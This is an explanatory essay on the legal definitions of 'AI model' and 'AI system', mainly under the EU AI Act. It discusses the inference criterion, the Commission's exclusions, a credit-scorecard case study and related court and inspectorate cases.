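The OECD defined AI systems, and most of these laws do the same. But a law about systems may not cover a company that trains a language model and licenses it to hundreds of others. The EU therefore added separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It didn't define "AI model" on its own, and the Act's recitals describe a model only as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

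Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms in official and academic texts, but only 43 definitions of AI models. Many of these 43 define a model only by its relation to a system, or cover one type of model without saying what a model is in general.

Two disputes show what depends on the boundary between an AI model and an AI system. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because parts they had added to the system elicited the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the use of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have left traces in the model itself, which changes to the service could not remove. The Italian case was about privacy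 law, so a better definition of a model would not have decided it, though it might have made the limits of the remedy more obvious.

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, which determines how those numbers combine. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In a coding agent, the tools and the loop are therefore part of the system. A start-up that licenses a model changes the system if it adds a new tool, and changes the model if further training alters its parameters.

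One advantage of the proposal is that an engineer could apply it. But it is designed for neural networks, so it offers little help with an expert system, whose "model" may be a set of rules that nobody trained.

Legislators can easily confuse AI models with AI systems. California's SB 53, for example, defines an AI *model* as an "engineered or machine-based system", followed by wording that ultimately comes from the OECD's definition of a system. The confusion probably does little harm in SB 53, because the law's main duties concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and few developers will need the definition to tell whether they have one.

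In the EU, the distinction between an AI model and an AI system now also affects who supervises a product. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group. A national authority normally supervises a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model. If the start-up retrains that model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one, its supervisor could change.

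## Which software counts: the dispute over inference

Payroll programs and tax calculators meet most of the EU's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, though hardly anyone would call them AI. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada uses tax calculators, spell checkers and appointment software to show how little most parts of the definition exclude. According to Poretschkin, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker had already regarded the capability to infer as decisive in 2024, because conventional software can have all the other features.

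Autonomy does little to narrow the definition either. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that waits for a person to type something in is still autonomous enough if it then generates the output by itself. The remaining criterion is inference, which the Commission calls an "indispensable condition".

### What recital 12 adds

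Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, like the OECD, treats both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from data as inference. The techniques that enable inference are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from encoded knowledge or a symbolic description of the task. Inference must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The definition excludes software that only executes "rules defined solely by natural persons".

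The boundary is hard to draw because people also write the rules of expert systems, which belong to the logic- and knowledge-based family. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) point out that every program could be described as logic-based. They try to draw the boundary using the word "how" in the definition. On their reading, a system that has learned from data how to decide asylum claims is AI. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form that a machine can run, is not AI however complex it is, because it doesn't infer how to produce its output.

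An asylum system built purely on logic is harder to classify. Hermanns and colleagues would count it as AI only if it first inferred a method of deciding and then applied that method to the case. If it directly applied rules written by humans, they would consider it ordinary software. They informally surveyed some logicians about whether a purely logical system could infer its own method and then apply it, and the answers did not support the idea.

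This reading gives a clear answer for most programs, but it leaves almost no systems in recital 12's second family of techniques. Hermanns and colleagues allow that expert systems with a large knowledge base might be an exception. They also report an objection from the legal scholar Christoph Krönke, who wants the Act to cover complex rule-based systems because these can be as opaque as other AI.

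### The Commission's four exclusions

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but companies and supervisors have little other guidance. In them, the Commission accepts that some systems infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the Act, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It describes four groups of such systems.

| Excluded group | The Commission's reason | Examples |
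|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | The system only makes an established method faster or more efficient | Learned approximations of clouds in a weather model; sharing out satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | The system follows fixed instructions or only describes data | Filtering a customer database; a sales dashboard |
| Classical heuristics | The system applies predefined rules instead of learning from data | A chess program that uses minimax search |
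| Simple prediction | A basic statistical rule could perform as well | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |

Most of the examples are sensible, since people don't need an artificial intelligence law to protect them from a sales dashboard. But the reasons given for them conflict with recital 12 and with each other.

### Where the reasons conflict

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, on optimisation, has caused the most confusion. The Commission writes that the excluded models "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission could answer that it means only narrow inference, but the recital contains no such category.

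The Commission's definition of basic data processing makes this problem worse. In paragraph 46, the Commission limits the term to systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, but the weather and satellite examples both contain machine-learning models.

The Commission also suggests that long use can indicate that a system is basic. In Conventus Law's *EU*, the law firm Linklaters likens this to the idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do, and considers it an unprincipled way to draw the line. Oddly, today's chatbots could also count as basic once they have been in use for many years.

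The chess example is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39, where the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques. Minimax is a search method. The program looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, scores the resulting positions with a formula and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The OECD counts game-playing programs, including Deep Blue, as AI, but under paragraph 48 Deep Blue would probably not be an AI system in the EU.

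The Commission excludes the chess program because it can judge positions without having learned from data. But every traditional expert system also works without having learned from data. The Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI in paragraph 39, yet in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how the two differ.

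The Commission also makes a smaller slip about outputs. It writes in paragraph 54 that predictions need the least human involvement, while the OECD's memorandum calls them the least autonomous output. Four paragraphs later, the Commission describes decisions as fully automated, without any human intervention, so predictions can hardly need less. The *GenAI compliance FAQ* from the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) follows the OECD's order. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for data protection officers, repeats the Commission's view. Perhaps the Commission meant that a computer can make a prediction without help, even if a person must then decide what to do about it. The slip doesn't affect which systems the Act covers, so it matters much less than paragraph 42.

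### Two scorecards for the same borrowers

Paragraph 42 matters for uses such as credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Lenders often score credit with logistic regression, a method much older than the current boom in AI. During the Commission's consultation on the definition, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression was AI.

The method calculates p, the probability of a default, with a formula whose form people choose in advance:

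p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of facts about the borrower, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results and b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the values of w and b that best fit past borrowers but doesn't change the form of the formula.

Poretschkin grades systems by how much of the process that turns input into output comes from data. This scale covers only systems that learn, so it can't be used to decide whether expert systems or chess programs count as AI systems.

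| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people specify the whole calculation | Hand-written rules, simple averages |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula of fixed form | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options the system uses | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3a | The structure itself, as explicit rules | Decision trees |
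| 3b | The structure itself, without explicit rules | Comparing a new case with the most similar old ones |
| 4 | Also the features in which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks, including language models |

Poretschkin then built two credit scorecards to predict whether a borrower would fall more than 90 days behind on payments. Both were built from the same public dataset, which has 150,000 cases and 10 features, such as monthly income and the number of earlier late payments. Poretschkin left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, and trained both scorecards on 70% of the cases and tested them on the other 30%.

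A scorecard divides each feature into ranges, called bins, and assigns points to each bin. On both of these cards, 20 extra points double the odds that the borrower will not default. A borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points on either card, while a borrower with one such payment loses 13 points on one card and 14 on the other.

The cards differ in how their bins were set. For the semi-automated card, a decision tree minimised entropy, a measure of how mixed a bin is, to find the boundaries that best separated defaulters from other borrowers. If a share q of the borrowers in a bin default, the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is zero when all have the same outcome and highest when half default. People set some limits, such as requiring every bin to hold at least 5% of the cases. A program then added features one at a time, as long as each one improved the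 predictions enough.

For the manual card, the researchers studied tables of default rates, drew the boundaries themselves and selected features using a fixed threshold of usefulness. Logistic regression set the final weights on both cards.

Poretschkin grades a whole system by its most data-driven component. The decision tree therefore puts the semi-automated card at level 3a, while the manual card stays at level 1, a difference that the final regression alone would not show.

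The usual measure of how well such cards work is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A lender can flag everyone whose estimated risk is above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises the share of defaulters the lender catches (the true positive rate), but also the share of non-defaulters it flags (the false positive rate). The curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the chance that the card rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

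The semi-automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502. Out of 10,000 such pairs of borrowers, the semi-automated card would rank about 15 more correctly. The gap is somewhat larger in average precision, a measure better suited to rare defaults, at 0.3737 against 0.3602. A borrower would probably not notice either difference.

### Two readings of paragraph 42

If paragraph 42 excludes regression models, the manual scorecard at level 1 may fall outside the Act while the semi-automated one falls inside. It would be unclear whether the Act covers level 2. Two banks could therefore score the same applicant almost identically, but only one would have to meet the high-risk requirements when they start to apply in December 2027.

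That would also give lenders a strange incentive to replace automated steps with manual ones. Poretschkin finds that merging two similar bins leaves a scorecard at level 3a, because the tree's structure survives, but that replacing all the tree's boundaries with ones chosen by people removes this source of inference. A bank could therefore pay analysts to redraw the bins and select the features by hand, which would take the scorecard outside the Act's scope with hardly any loss of accuracy.

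On the other reading, fitting the weights is already inference because the system derives a model from data, so both scorecards are AI systems. Villalobos-Quesada reaches a similar result from the grammar of paragraph 42, which gives regression as an example of the established methods that other systems speed up. She thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude the systems that speed up these methods, not regression itself. Poretschkin finds it hard to see why the Commission mentioned regression there, because regression models don't normally involve speeding up an optimisation method.

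The wider reading is better supported. It fits recital 12, which refers to deriving models from data. When two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it would keep simple statistical techniques out of the definition, it replied that neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 explicitly excludes statistical methods. It would also be odd for legislators to list credit scoring as high-risk while exempting one of the most common ways of doing it.

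The Dutch justice inspectorate has already applied the wider reading. In a February 2026 report on the software that probation officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending, it held that one tool, OxRec, is a high-risk AI system. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) discusses the report. OxRec's developers had used a regression method from the 1970s to find how factors such as age and earlier convictions related to reoffending among 37,100 Swedish prisoners. People chose the factors and the algorithm found their weights, which would put OxRec at about level 1.

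The inspectorate also held that three tools for assessing sex offenders are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing because those tools rest on statistical research too. They note that computer scientists usually count naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, as machine learning, although it is about as simple as OxRec's regression. Whether people call a method statistics or machine learning depends partly on their discipline.

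Bijlsma and colleagues warn that the wider reading could turn the AI Act into a statistics act, covering routine methods in schools, banks and hospitals. On the narrow reading, however, the Act does not cover some software that can influence whether a person goes free, a use it expressly classifies as high-risk.

Villalobos-Quesada couldn't settle whether a logistic-regression tool from a project she works on counts as an AI system. The tool uses an online questionnaire to estimate a person's chance of having a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions, and training determined the weights. In use, the tool only computes a sum that a person could do by hand. One could argue that a law about products should look mainly at the finished product, which hardly infers anything. The Commission takes the opposite view, that a system need not show every element of the definition in both development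 and use.

### Should a law define AI at all?

Some scholars would avoid the dispute over inference altogether. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) by Jonas Schuett, which Poretschkin cites, argues that laws shouldn't rely on a definition of AI because most existing definitions don't meet the requirements for legal ones. Schuett proposes that lawmakers target the sources of risk directly, such as particular uses. For example, a law on credit scoring could apply to every scorecard, regardless of who set its bins.

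The usual reply is that the Act already works this way, since its heavy duties depend mostly on what a system is for. The Commission says in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, which is fair except that it leaves out the mild duty on staff knowledge of AI. Linklaters adds that the regulated uses will often need technology sophisticated enough to be clearly AI, so the grey area has little practical importance.

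This reply works for most software. It makes little practical difference whether a chess program or a weather model counts as AI, because neither is a high-risk use. But the reply assumes that borderline techniques are rarely put to regulated uses, and in credit scoring they are used all the time. OxRec is another example. A simple regression can do the job in these fields, so the definition decides whether people get the Act's protection. The reply therefore fails for some of the uses that legislators worried about most.

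Schuett's approach would close this gap, but it would also cover a bank's hand-written table of points, which almost nobody calls AI. That seems acceptable for uses that the Act already lists as high-risk, because a person whom the bank turns down has much the same need for an accurate and fair assessment whether a decision tree or an analyst set the income bands. Such broad coverage would be a much bigger problem in a general law without a list of uses, because nothing else would limit the law's scope.

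### The cases in Luxembourg

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 3(1) with final authority, and it does so when national courts send it questions. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has sent all three of the requests that have attracted attention in connection with the Act.

In Case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic billing falls under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, mostly on Article 86 and consumer law. Several cite an "Article 3(1)", but each time it is an article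 of one of two consumer directives, not the AI Act. None of the questions is about what counts as an AI system, although billing software that applies a price list looks like a good example of human-written rules.

C-502/25 involved the same company and customer. The Court rejected it on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the national court had not given enough information. The rules require a national court to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU provisions relate to national law.

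Case C-245/25 comes closest to addressing the definition. In this dispute between two insurers, an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. The software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists ten questions, one of which is whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert in this way.

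To answer fully, the Court would have to consider whether such a program is an AI system. Recital 12 suggests that it isn't if it only applies equations that its programmers wrote. But the Court could avoid the issue by finding that the program falls outside the relevant high-risk category, which covers systems for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority. EU Law Radar notes that, on a literal reading, an expert is not such an authority.

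In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that C-806/24 and C-245/25 were still before the Court and doubted that either could yet succeed under Article 86. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August. No known judgment, from Luxembourg or a national court, interprets Article 3(1). Supervisors must meanwhile decide for themselves which software counts, as the Dutch inspectorate did, and Bijlsma and colleagues see a real risk that authorities across 27 member states will reach different answers.
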